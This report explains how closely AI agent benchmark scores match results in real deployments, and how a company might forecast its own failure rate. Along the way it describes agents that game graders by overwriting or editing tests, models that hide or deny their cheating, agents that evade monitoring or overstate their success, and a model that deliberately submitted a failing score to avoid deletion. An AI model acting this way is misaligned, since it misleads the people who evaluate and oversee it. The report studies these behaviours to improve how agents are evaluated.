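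Inspecting suspicious successes also helps. Zhu and colleagues did this for CVE-Bench, where agents attack websites with known weaknesses. In one type of attack, the agent makes a database pause and infers information from the delay. The grader passed any run in which the pause command appeared in the database's log, even if the database never ran it. This had raised scores by 32.5 points. In another type of attack, the agent had to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. Trial runs always passed because the agent could contact the server itself. Blocking that route lowered success rates by 10 points.

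Benchmark makers have to keep the tests out of reach to stop agents from tampering with them. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected archive, but an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password, for example with a test that always passes. It is safer to run the grader somewhere the agent can't access. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) describes such a set-up for agents that improve scientific models. The working agent never has access to the test data, a separate agent calculates the score with a standard program, and a third looks for cheating in the record of each run. The researchers checked the third agent's judgements against people's.

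Unseen tests catch programs that work only on the examples, but they may add little if the aim is to detect cheating. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems in an environment where they could easily edit the tests or write in the expected answers. An LLM judge detected the clear cases well, and unseen tests improved detection only slightly. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' findings, because a program can fail unseen tests when the agent has simply made mistakes. The record of the run shows how the agent produced the program, which helps distinguish mistakes from cheating.

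Reading that record gets harder as runs get longer. *Meta AI 推出 HackBench 基准* (杨, 2026) reports on a test in which models had to find the cheating commands in 169 records of AI agents doing research. Each record contained 264 commands on average, and typically only one was a cheat. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 64.88 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed cheats and false alarms. The researchers had inserted most of the cheats into honest runs, so the score for natural cheating could be different. Even so, an automatic audit that reports no cheating in a long run is weak evidence that there was none.

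*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and automatically detects when an agent takes one, so it needs no judge. The planted shortcuts can be counted reliably, and a model's count may indicate how inclined it is to cheat. But this method can't detect shortcuts that the benchmark's makers overlooked.

Instructions to the agent also help reduce cheating. In Kouremetis's study, stricter instructions cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating under the strictest version, and four cheated more with an instruction than without one. Instructions can encourage cheating too. When Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, 33% of them cheated in the first round. Asking agents afterwards whether they cheated is not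 a dependable check. The AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models often failed to acknowledge their attempts to cheat and called those attempts wrong less than half the time.

Far fewer passes are accepted when several checks are applied together. Sediqin and colleagues accepted a recorded pass only if it met four conditions: the benchmark's own grader passed the saved output again, the agent had produced the answer by traceable work, its closing message contained no serious false claim, and five new runs all gave the same kind of result. Only 19 of 84 passes on Agents' Last Exam and 76 of 180 on Terminal-Bench met all four.

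The other passes were not necessarily false. A pass could fail the first condition because nobody could rerun the grader offline, and a good run fails the last one if the agent is inconsistent. Inconsistency was the main reason for rejection on Terminal-Bench. The 76 are best understood as the passes with good evidence of both honest work and a repeatable result.

### What more runs do to grading errors

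Suppose an agent does the job properly in 60% of its runs, and the grader randomly fails 15% of the good runs and passes 5% of the bad ones. The expected score is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 53%. Over ten runs, the grader might make no mistakes or three, so its errors add to the variation in the score. Over thousands of runs, the share of runs it grades wrongly stays close to the average, so its errors add almost no variation.

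More runs therefore average out the random variation in the grader's errors, but the score settles at 53% rather than the true rate of 60%. It would settle at the true rate only if there were as many false passes as false failures.

Grading the same run several times and taking the majority verdict can correct random errors rather than average them. If each verdict independently has a 2% chance of wrongly failing a met criterion, the majority of three verdicts is wrong only about 0.1% of the time. With eight criteria, 99% of flawless runs would then pass, compared with 85% after a single grading.

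Neither method helps if the judge makes the same mistake every time. Suppose it rejects any dinner note that describes a source as "the email from the restaurant" instead of giving its name, although the user would know which email the agent meant. It will reject such notes in the first run and in the 846th, and three verdicts on the same note will agree. More runs will shrink the standard error, making the wrong score look more precise.

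Such an error can also distort comparisons between agents. If one agent usually gives file names and another describes its sources in words, the first will score higher on every task of this kind, even if users find both equally helpful. To detect the error, a person has to read some of the finished notes and compare their own verdicts with the judge's.

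## How closely do scores match results in real use?

To learn whether benchmark scores predict results in real use, researchers would have to score many agent configurations on a benchmark and then track how the same configurations perform in real use. They would also need a measure of success that the benchmark's makers did not define, such as the share of travel expense claims that the accounts department sends back.

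A correlation based on only a few configurations is very uncertain. If 11 configurations gave a correlation of 0.7 between score and later success, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.92. With 50 configurations, it would run from about 0.52 to 0.82.

No published study seems to meet all of these conditions. One reason is that many companies don't use benchmarks for the agents they deploy. In *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 75% of the case studies had no benchmark. Those teams relied on monitoring, user feedback and A/B tests, in which a company gives each user one of two versions at random and compares the results. Five teams had built their own benchmarks, but the tasks were too specialised to reuse elsewhere. Each existing study therefore covers only part of the relationship between benchmark scores and results in daily use.

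### Would the maintainers accept the code?

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, studied whether the people who maintain the software would accept fixes that pass the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects reviewed 296 patches by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. They decided whether they would merge each patch into the project's main code, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

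Maintainers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divides each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34%, for example, becomes 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 35 points. The published figures imply that the maintainers accepted a little under 40% of the models' patches that had passed the tests.

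Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a fault. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards, and the tests check neither. Running the agents more often would not have exposed either kind of problem. A more lenient threshold for acceptance made little difference. When METR counted every patch that a maintainer rated as more than 80% of the way to acceptable, scores still fell by about half.

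The agents may still have been capable of acceptable work. They had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments on a patch and revises it. METR expects that better prompting would solve many of the style problems. The reviews were also hypothetical, and the maintainers worked without their projects' usual automatic checks. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the agents.

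Five models are too few for a useful correlation, but the study shows that models with similar scores can differ in ways that matter to users. GPT-5 passed the automated tests on 61 of the 95 tasks and Claude Opus 4 on 60, yet METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality. The benchmark reflected large differences more reliably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored far higher than the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and also produced many more patches that the maintainers would merge.

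### Does a useful score save time?

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial to test whether AI tools save developers time, which they could do even if developers rejected half of an agent's patches. Sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the best models at the time could fix 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified by themselves.

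According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective?*, a newsletter article about the trial, developers with AI spent less time on coding, research and testing, but they spent even more time writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reviewing its output than they saved.

An agent with the same pass rate can save or lose time, depending on how long prompting, waiting and checking take. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes by hand, and an agent gets it right half the time. If those steps take 20 minutes, and the developer redoes every failed job by hand, the average job takes 20 + 0.5 × 60 = 50 minutes, which is 10 minutes less than doing it by hand. If those steps take 40 minutes, the average rises to 70 minutes, which is 10 minutes more.

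Newer results are more favourable to AI, though less reliable. METR (2026) reported on a second study that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, because the people and tasks that gained most from AI were likely missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting jobs that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

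Neither study compared models with different benchmark scores, so they can't show whether a higher score leads to a larger saving. But the first trial shows that a score of around 50% on SWE-bench Verified didn't guarantee any saving for experienced developers working on code they knew well.

### What happened to the code

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) followed coding agents in ordinary programming work. Its data came from developers who had installed a tool that records their sessions with agents and links them to commits, the changes a developer saves to a project. In the first data release, in April 2026, 44.3% of the code written by agents survived into commits. By September, the dataset had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 projects, and the share had risen to 59.4%.

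Better agents may explain some of the rise, but the sample also changed. The September release contains more than three times as many sessions, and the share that used Claude Code fell from 85% to 68.8%.

The survival rate is also an imperfect measure of success, because a developer may delete good code after a change of plan or keep faulty code without reading it. In sessions where agents wrote almost all the committed code, 65.0% of their output survived, compared with 55.9% where people and agents shared the work. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher rate could mean that the code was better or that developers checked it less carefully. Still, most deletions seem to have been real rejections. In an audit of 100 deleted pieces of code, 92 did not reappear in the commit in any form.

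An LLM judge also rated the success of whole sessions, averaging 73.2 out of 100. This is probably too high, because the data omit sessions in which the developer abandoned everything the agent produced. If 20% of all sessions ended that way and each scored zero, the average would be 58.6. Records of real use can therefore be as unrepresentative as a benchmark, so anyone comparing the two has to check both for missing failures.

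*SWE-chat* doesn't include benchmark scores for the same configurations, so it can't show whether high-scoring agents had more of their code accepted. It does record how developers behave, and two later benchmarks have used it to build simulated users.

### Real customers and simulated ones

In τ-bench and many similar tests, a language model plays the customer. Two studies replaced it with people and kept the original tasks and grader.

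In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, and tested 31 language models in the same role. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. It scored higher with most of the general-purpose models than with people.

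The simulated customers were easier to help. They tended to give their full name, email address and order number at once, while a person might give only a first name and mention a return. They were also more polite and wrote at greater length. Very short messages made up 29.0% of people's messages but only 1.0% of GPT-4o's. When Zhou and colleagues used these findings to write a more realistic prompt for one model, some of its behaviour became more human, but it resembled people less overall.

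The participants also disagreed with the automatic grader about which conversations had succeeded. They judged 70.6% of the failed conversations successful, and 33% of the passed ones unsuccessful or only partly successful. Combined with the 63.6% pass rate, these figures imply that participants considered about 68% of all conversations successful, which is close to the grader's rate. But the participants and the grader agreed on only about 53% of individual conversations, slightly less than the roughly 55% expected if their verdicts were unrelated.

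Either the participants' judgements or τ-bench's grades could be wrong. A customer can't see the airline's database and may believe the agent has cancelled a booking when it hasn't. The participants were also acting out someone else's problem, and some of τ-bench's tasks have known faults. The overall pass rate was close to the participants' own success rate, but an airline still could not use the individual pass-or-fail grades to predict which customers would be satisfied.

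Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran a smaller set of tasks with a more varied group of people. They first ran the retail tasks five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, then chose three tasks at each level of success, from no passes to five. The average success rate with simulated customers was therefore 50% by design. With participants in the United States as customers, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time.

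The two rates differed more on some groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulated customer, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed three times out of five in simulation. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents on the hardest tasks and overestimates them on moderately hard ones.

Regression to the mean would produce some of this pattern even if the simulated customers behaved exactly like people, because the researchers grouped the tasks by the results of only five runs. New simulated runs on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the difference regression to the mean explains.

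That problem doesn't affect comparisons between groups of people. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained significant after the researchers allowed for age, education, task difficulty and experience with AI. A benchmark with one simulated customer would give a single success rate for both groups, no matter how many times the agent ran.

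Scores also depend on which model simulates the customer. Across all 115 retail tasks, the same agent passed 67.0% of runs when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

Both studies tested how well simulation predicts one agent's success rate, not how well it ranks different agents. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then checking the ranking with people on a smaller set of tasks.

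### What companies found in live experiments

Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026), in *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, come closest to the ideal study. They work at Nubank, a digital bank that has an interest in showing that its agents and testing methods work. They compared 11 versions of an agent that helps customers whose bank cards haven't arrived. LLM judges first checked test conversations for faults, such as failing to look up the delivery data. The judges agreed with Nubank's analysts in 73% to 89% of cases, depending on the fault. Nubank then deployed the agents and asked real customers, straight after the conversation, how likely they were to recommend the service.

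Versions with fewer faults had more satisfied customers. The two best versions cut the average failure rate by about 20 to 25 percentage points and raised the satisfaction score by 37 points. Another version hardly reduced the failure rate or changed the satisfaction score. Gupta and colleagues call the correlation strong but don't give a coefficient in the text.

The share of problems solved without human staff also rose, by 29 points, so the higher satisfaction score probably isn't explained by the support agent passing difficult customers to staff, which can raise the score.

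How Nubank developed the agent weakens the evidence. Later versions had more tools, including one for ordering a replacement card, so test results and customer satisfaction could both be expected to improve from version to version. Nubank also used the test scores to reject unpromising versions. Customers never used them, so nobody knows whether they would have done as badly as the tests predicted.

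Results for other Nubank agents suggest that the size of an improvement in testing is a poor guide to the size of the live gain:

| Agent's job | Fall in test failures | Rise in live satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | about 20 to 25 points | 37 points |
| Debt management | 3.5 points | 40 points |
| Credit limits | 15 and 11 points on two measures | 4.5 points |

The three jobs had different tests and different starting points, which could explain the mismatch. But the mismatch still means a Nubank team couldn't use the relationship found for card delivery to forecast customer satisfaction with a new debt agent.

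*From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) has a stronger design in one respect, because the researchers fixed their prediction method before the users in each experiment saw the new version. They predicted the outcomes of 113 comparisons from eight A/B tests of a conversational assistant. The method never predicted a change in the wrong direction, and its F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and missed changes, was 81.1%. However, because the comparisons come from only eight experiments, they provide less evidence than 113 separate ones would. The outcome measured was also engagement, not success. A user who has to correct an assistant three times may send more messages than one whose first request works.

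Cursor reports that its own benchmark matches live results better than public benchmarks do. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain explains that the tasks come from the company's engineers' own sessions and keep the short, vague wording of real requests. This makes the claim plausible, but Jain gives no correlation coefficient. Cursor chose both the tasks and the live measures, and it profits if developers trust its judgement of models.

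A model can also improve on tests but do worse in real use, as happened at Microsoft. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a model that suggests edits as a developer types, a simpler job than an agent's. The new model did better than its predecessor on three code completion tests, including one that requires several lines of code, where accuracy rose from 75.9% to 82.3%. But in a live experiment, developers dismissed 12% more suggestions than before and kept 13% fewer of the suggested characters after 30 seconds.

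In the live experiment, the older system included a separate model for completing code, which the offline comparison left out. An offline test against the whole system might have given a better warning.

Microsoft then changed how the editor handled suggestions, for example by not showing ignored ones again. With the same new model, developers dismissed 10% fewer suggestions than with the old system, and the drop in kept characters was no longer statistically significant. The improvement in dismissals was uncertain after Microsoft corrected for testing 12 measures. The results still suggest that users' experience depended heavily on software that the offline tests of the model didn't cover.

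### Where 0.41 and 0.83 come from

*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehta, 2025) claims that accuracy alone has a correlation of 0.41 with "production success", while a combined score called CLEAR has a correlation of 0.83. By default, CLEAR gives equal weight to cost, speed, task success, compliance with rules, and reliability over repeated runs.

Mehta ran six agents on 300 business tasks. Fifteen people who lead AI projects at companies then each looked at results on 40 tasks and rated, on a five-point scale, how ready the agents were for deployment. The paper's abstract calls these ratings "production success". Mehta didn't follow any of the agents in production, so the correlations measure how well each score matched expert opinion.

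A score with more components might be expected to match the experts' opinion better. The experts valued reliability most, followed by compliance and cost, and CLEAR includes all three. Their ratings usefully show that they look beyond accuracy, but can't show whether agents with high CLEAR scores later fail less often.

The number of cases used to calculate the correlations is also unclear. If Mehta compared the averages of six agents, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.60 to 0.92 for the correlation of 0.41, and from 0.06 to 0.98 for the correlation of 0.83. Six agents would be too few to show that either score was better than the other.

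Mehta reports a p-value of 0.03 for the first correlation, meaning that chance alone would produce one at least that strong 3% of the time. The p-value would be about 0.42 if each of the six agents counted as one case, and far below 0.001 if each of the 600 ratings did. A p-value of 0.03 would require about 28 cases, which matches neither the number of agents nor the number of ratings.

Mehta also reports that one agent passed 70.3% of single runs but had a 72.8% chance of passing eight runs in a row, which is impossible on the same tasks. The two figures may describe different tasks, because Mehta measured reliability on only 60 of the 300, but Mehta calls the increase a drop. The 0.41 and 0.83 figures are therefore weak evidence even about expert opinion.

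### When rankings carry over

There is better evidence that benchmarks can sort models into a broadly correct order. *AgentVQA* (2026) tests the visual skills that agents need, using fixed questions instead of a live environment. It compared its ranking of 12 models with the ranking from SpatialWorld, where agents act in simulated spaces. The rank correlation was 0.895 for the most closely related part of *AgentVQA*. A sample of 12 models makes that figure imprecise, but the true value is probably above 0.6. Fixed questions can therefore give much the same order as a live environment when both require similar skills.

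Both of those are still benchmarks. *PACE* (2026) cites several analyses somewhat closer to real use, in which combined scores on ordinary question-and-answer tests predicted how models ranked when people compared their answers and picked the better one. *PACE* acknowledges that preferring an answer is very different from having an agent complete a job.

High correlations like these depend partly on including both strong and weak models. On ShellBench, pass rates range from below 20% to above 60%, and almost any sensible test would rank the strongest models above the weakest. The correlation across all the models could stay high even if the top three changed places. A benchmark is therefore more reliable for ruling out weak models than for choosing between two leading ones.

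In *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues (2026) propose judging a benchmark by how well its ranking holds on tasks outside it, which they call predictive validity, and outline a pilot study. This would show only whether a ranking carries over to other test tasks, so researchers would still have to compare the ranking with results in real use.

### What stays outside the test

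Users can turn a failed attempt into a success. In *SWE-chat*'s Claude Code sessions, developers interrupted the agent or objected to its work after about half of their prompts, and the agent stopped to ask a question in about 3% of turns. Most coding benchmarks give complete instructions and grade the first finished attempt, so they don't measure how well an agent responds to correction. A score can therefore be too low for a patient developer, who may get good work from an agent that fails the benchmark. It can also be too high for a customer who gives up after one wrong answer, even if the agent would have recovered.

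The information an agent relies on also changes. If a company raises its hotel allowance in March, a benchmark that uses last year's policy will still count the old figure as correct, no matter how many times the agent runs.

Mistakes can also build up from one job to the next. Benchmarks restore the starting files before every run, but an office agent works with files its earlier jobs have changed. Suppose an agent updates a list of suppliers every week and has a 2% chance of corrupting an entry each time. It would score 98% on a benchmark, but if nobody checked the list, there would be a 65% chance of at least one error after a year, and other jobs might by then have used the wrong entry.

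Some failures also take time to appear. Baumann and colleagues used a program to look for security weaknesses in code that developers had committed. It flagged 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines in code written almost entirely by agents and 0.12 in code written by people. The program can raise false alarms, and people may have given agents different kinds of work, so the agents may not have caused the whole difference. But a test that checks only whether a new feature works would pass code with such a weakness, and the weakness might not cause harm until months later.

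A single report of an accident with a deployed agent can show that a safeguard doesn't always work, and developers can turn it into a new test. Such reports rarely provide a failure rate, because nobody counts the uneventful runs, and companies may not notice or disclose every accident. Logs of ordinary sessions can fill part of this gap. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis of *SWE-chat* by the research group Transluce, which found serious attempts to evade monitoring in 1.9% of sessions and exaggerated claims of success in 1.8%. The sessions came from developers who chose to share them, so these rates may not apply to a bank or a hospital.

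### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In "How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor" (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was being tested in 96% of alignment evaluation cases. These evaluations test whether a model keeps to its intended goals and rules when it has an opportunity to break them.

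An agent can't gain a skill it lacks just by suspecting that it is being tested. If it misreads a blurred receipt in an office, it will probably misread the same receipt in a test. Recognising a test is therefore less likely to distort scores for ordinary tasks than measurements of how an agent chooses to behave.

However, many task benchmarks measure both. More than half of ShellBench's criteria concern safety, and if an agent protects private messages more carefully when it suspects a test, its safety results will be better than its behaviour in use. It might also try harder to work out what a grader wants. Suspecting a test can also lower an agent's score. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an analysis by a policy research institute, describes a model that worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

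The 96% figure measures how often the model considered that it might be in a test. It doesn't measure how often the model changed its behaviour as a result, so it can't show how large any of these effects would be. It also comes from alignment evaluations, which often contain unusual temptations, so the rate could be lower for a request to compare receipts. If the model considered this equally often during real office work, it wouldn't create a difference between tests and real use.

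A model can recognise that it is being tested without saying so, so reading its output is not enough to rule this out. IAPS reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous model's figures were 72% and 11%.

A benchmark's makers could measure how signs of a test affect scores by giving agents two versions of each task, one with obvious signs and one that looks as much like real work as possible. A difference in pass rates or rule-breaking between the versions would show an effect. Finding no difference would be less informative, because the agents might have recognised both versions as tests. Comparing how often an agent breaks rules in the benchmark and in logs of similar real jobs avoids that problem, if the same checks can detect violations in both.

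## How can benchmark runs be turned into a forecast for one deployment?

Suppose a company wants to give its staff an assistant for expense work and needs to know how often it will fail. Because a published score can't provide that rate, the company can build a small benchmark from its own requests, use the results to forecast the failure rate, and check the forecast against real work before relying on it.

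### Sampling requests and fixing the agent

The company should draw requests at random from its log, including the dull and badly worded ones. If nobody has used an assistant there yet, it can use emails to the accounts department, though people may ask software for different things than they ask colleagues. Staff then rebuild the files each request needs and define what counts as success. Some requests will depend on systems nobody can copy. The company should count these rather than replace them with easier ones, because users will still make them.

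The company also has to specify the configuration. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) lists what to record: the model and its version, the harness and its settings, the tools, the access rights, the operating environment, the person responsible and the date. Access rights matter because an agent that can only read a test copy of the accounts poses a different risk from the same agent with permission to change the real ones.

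### More tasks or more runs?

A task that takes an employee two hours to build costs far more than a run. If building a task costs c and each run costs r, a budget K pays for M = K / (c + Nr) tasks with N runs each. Putting this M into the variance formula for a score gives (B + W/N)(c + Nr) / K, where B is the between-task variance and W the within-task variance. The result is smallest when

N = √(Wc / (Br))

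Suppose a task costs $100 to build and $1 to run, and the agent's variances match those of GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench (B = 0.147 and W = 0.088). The best number of runs is then about eight. A budget of $10,000 would give these results:

| Runs of each task | Tasks | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 97 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 92 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 83 | 4.3 |
| 50 | 66 | 4.7 |

Running each task anywhere from three to twenty times is almost as good as running it eight times, so the company doesn't need to know its costs precisely. If tasks are cheap to build, it should build more of them instead of repeating runs. With these variances, a second run of each task is worthwhile only if building a task costs more than about 3.3 times as much as running it once.

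Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive the same rule and apply it to 16 models that each attempted 99 programming problems five times with each of two prompts. For the median model, even unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by only 14%. They conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to estimate the two variances, and that two or three runs are enough to do so. The models wrote each program in one go, without tools, so an agent's figures may differ. GPT-6 Astra's variances imply a maximum narrowing of 21%.

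A team can also use the method in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026), which narrows the interval when repeated runs of the same task tend to agree. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the method gave narrower intervals on average than uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. Both studies tested their methods on benchmark data, and neither used them to plan a deployment.

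### What the grader needs to see

If the company uses an LLM judge, it should give the judge the agent's actions and the resulting files as well as the final message. Lv and colleagues compared two judges with human verdicts on 281 RealClawBench cases. A judge given only the task, the rubric and the agent's final output matched the human verdict in 31.7% of cases. One also given evidence from the run, such as tool summaries and the results of automatic checks, matched it in 81.5%. The rate at which the judge wrongly marked work complete fell from 21.0% to 4.2%.

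That is still too many errors to ignore, so the company should also have people grade random samples of passed and failed runs, and use their grades to correct the pass rates.

### Weighting the results by what users ask for

If the tasks are a simple random sample of requests, their plain average already reflects the users' mix of work. The company needs to reweight the results if it deliberately built extra tasks for rare requests, or if it borrowed tasks from a public benchmark. The formula is

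forecast pass rate = Σ (category's share of real requests × pass rate in that category)

Lv and colleagues define a score of this kind for RealClawBench, using each category's share of the request log over a particular period. Their published tables don't include any values for it.

Suppose the company builds 30 tasks in each of three categories, runs each task eight times, and gets these results after correcting for grading errors:

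| Category | Share of requests | Pass rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about expense policy | 20% | 90% | 18 points |
| Comparing receipts with payments | 70% | 50% | 35 points |
| Updating supplier records | 10% | 70% | 7 points |

The plain average success rate is 70%, but the forecast for the deployment is 60% because most of its requests are of the kind the agent fails most often.

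If the company had built no tasks about receipts, the other two categories would contribute 25 points to the overall pass rate, and the agent's performance on the remaining 70% of requests would be unknown. The overall pass rate could then be anywhere from 25% to 95%. Rescaling the two known shares to add up to 100% would give a single figure of 83%, but this assumes that the agent handles receipts as well as it handles everything else. If record updates were missing instead, the range would be only 53% to 63%. The width of the range always equals the share of requests that the tasks don't cover, including requests that staff couldn't turn into tasks.

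A category with very few tasks is almost as bad. RealClawBench has only two tasks on converting or auditing documents. If half of an office's requests were of this kind and the agent passed about half of them, those two tasks alone would give the forecast a standard error of about 15 percentage points.

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) also recommends weighting categories by how often users encounter them. If those frequencies are unknown, it suggests reporting how much error rates vary between categories. For this company, any mix of the three kinds of work would give a pass rate between 50% and 90%.

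### Stating the interval

The standard error of the forecast is √(Σ s²v), where s is a category's share of requests and v is the variance of its estimated pass rate. If the ratio of between-task to within-task variance in each category is the same as for GPT-6 Astra on ShellBench, the standard error is 5.4 points. This gives the forecast failure rate of 40% a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 50%. Almost all the uncertainty comes from the receipts category. Dividing the 90 tasks in proportion to the requests (18, 63 and 9) would have reduced the standard error to 4.0 points but left only nine tasks for record updates, where a mistake may do the most harm.

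Two smaller errors hardly change the result. If staff estimated the shares by sorting 500 random requests, that adds an error of less than one point. Checking 400 runs by hand adds about 1.4 points. Because the squares of independent errors add, the total is still below 6 points.

The interval describes the long-run failure rate, and the number of failures in any one month also depends on chance. A department that makes 1,000 requests in a month should expect about 290 to 510 failures. A team that makes 20 should expect 3 to 13, so a month with four failures would not show that the forecast was wrong.

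This arithmetic doesn't account for differences between the test and the company's real work. The company can measure their effect only by comparing the forecast with the agent's results on that work.

### What happened when OpenAI checked its forecasts

OpenAI has made such a comparison for misbehaviour rather than failed tasks. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. After the model's release, the same graders checked real conversations.

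OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across several releases, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 would typically correspond to a real rate of about 7 or 15. The worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. The researchers finalized the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the real rates, but the forecasts included a change to the method that they made after the release.

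The team also compared the forecasts with the assumption that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation was closer to the actual rate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but was no better overall on the measure the team had chosen in advance. It did better on the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and was closer for 8 of them. A company that updates its agent should likewise check whether its forecast is more accurate than assuming last month's failure rate will continue.

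Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. Changes in what users asked mattered less. Without the differences in environment, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that a company with a perfect sample of requests could still make a poor forecast if its test copy of the accounting system is unrealistic.

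Agents depend on tools even more than chatbots do. To simulate GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, OpenAI replayed 120,000 records of its employees' work with GPT-5.4 and had another model imitate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original records and code, the simulation was almost impossible to distinguish from real use. OpenAI's results show that forecasting from real requests is practical on a large scale, but not how accurately the method would predict whether an agent finishes an expense claim.

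### Trial operation and staged release

In trial operation, the agent handles real requests but a person checks each result before anyone uses it. If the company checks 200 results, a gap of more than about 13 percentage points between the trial's failure rate and the forecast would be hard to explain by chance. Staff could then examine the failures to see whether the tasks, the grader or the test environment caused the gap.

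The 200 checked results would also give a more precise estimate of the failure rate than the benchmark did, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The benchmark is still useful because the company can use it to rule out a bad agent before staff spend time testing the agent themselves, and can rerun it after every update.

The trial depends on reviewers checking carefully, which they tend to do less when an agent is usually right. Hsu and colleagues recommend recording how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject the agent's proposals. They also suggest planting harmless but clearly wrong proposals, and blocking any that a reviewer approves. If reviewers catch 80% of the planted errors and reject 32% of the agent's real proposals, the true failure rate is about 32 / 0.8 = 40%. This assumes that real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones and that reviewers reject no good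 work.

The company can then release the agent in stages, starting with a small group of users and expanding only if failures stay below a threshold. This limits the damage from problems the trial missed, and each stage provides evidence for the next. If 3,000 jobs produce no serious errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the serious error rate. The company should choose the early users at random, because volunteers may bring easier work or be more forgiving. It also has to keep checking a random sample of results, since users won't report errors they don't notice.

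Hsu and colleagues list staged release and the ability to undo a change among their controls, but don't specify how large the stages should be. The best evidence that tests followed by live experiments can work for agents comes from Nubank, whose customer-support agents went through both.

### When the requests or the agent change

If the mix of requests changes, the company can reweight the existing pass rates without new runs. For example, if receipts fell to 40% of requests and record updates rose to 40%, the forecast would rise from 60% to 66%. Reweighting can't account for new kinds of request, or for a category that becomes harder, for example because staff start to submit receipts in foreign languages, so the company also needs to add new tasks from its log from time to time.

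Pass rates may be out of date after an update to the agent, but rerunning every task each time can be slow. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (She and Lin, 2026) tests ways to run fewer tasks, using a data-analysis agent at Meta with tens of thousands of monthly users. The agent's benchmark has 519 questions and takes about three hours to run. The paper uses 287 earlier runs of the benchmark to design each method and 287 later runs to test it.

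Meta adopted a method that ranks the questions by difficulty, divides the ranking into equal groups and takes the middle question from each. With 200 questions, the estimate differed from the full benchmark's score by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 1.8 for 200 random questions. Choosing each question based on the agent's earlier answers reduced the error to 1.0 point, but Meta preferred a fixed set because it is simpler and lets developers compare the same questions after every change. Another method, which assumed that questions with stable past results would keep those results, was less accurate than running a random sample of similar size.

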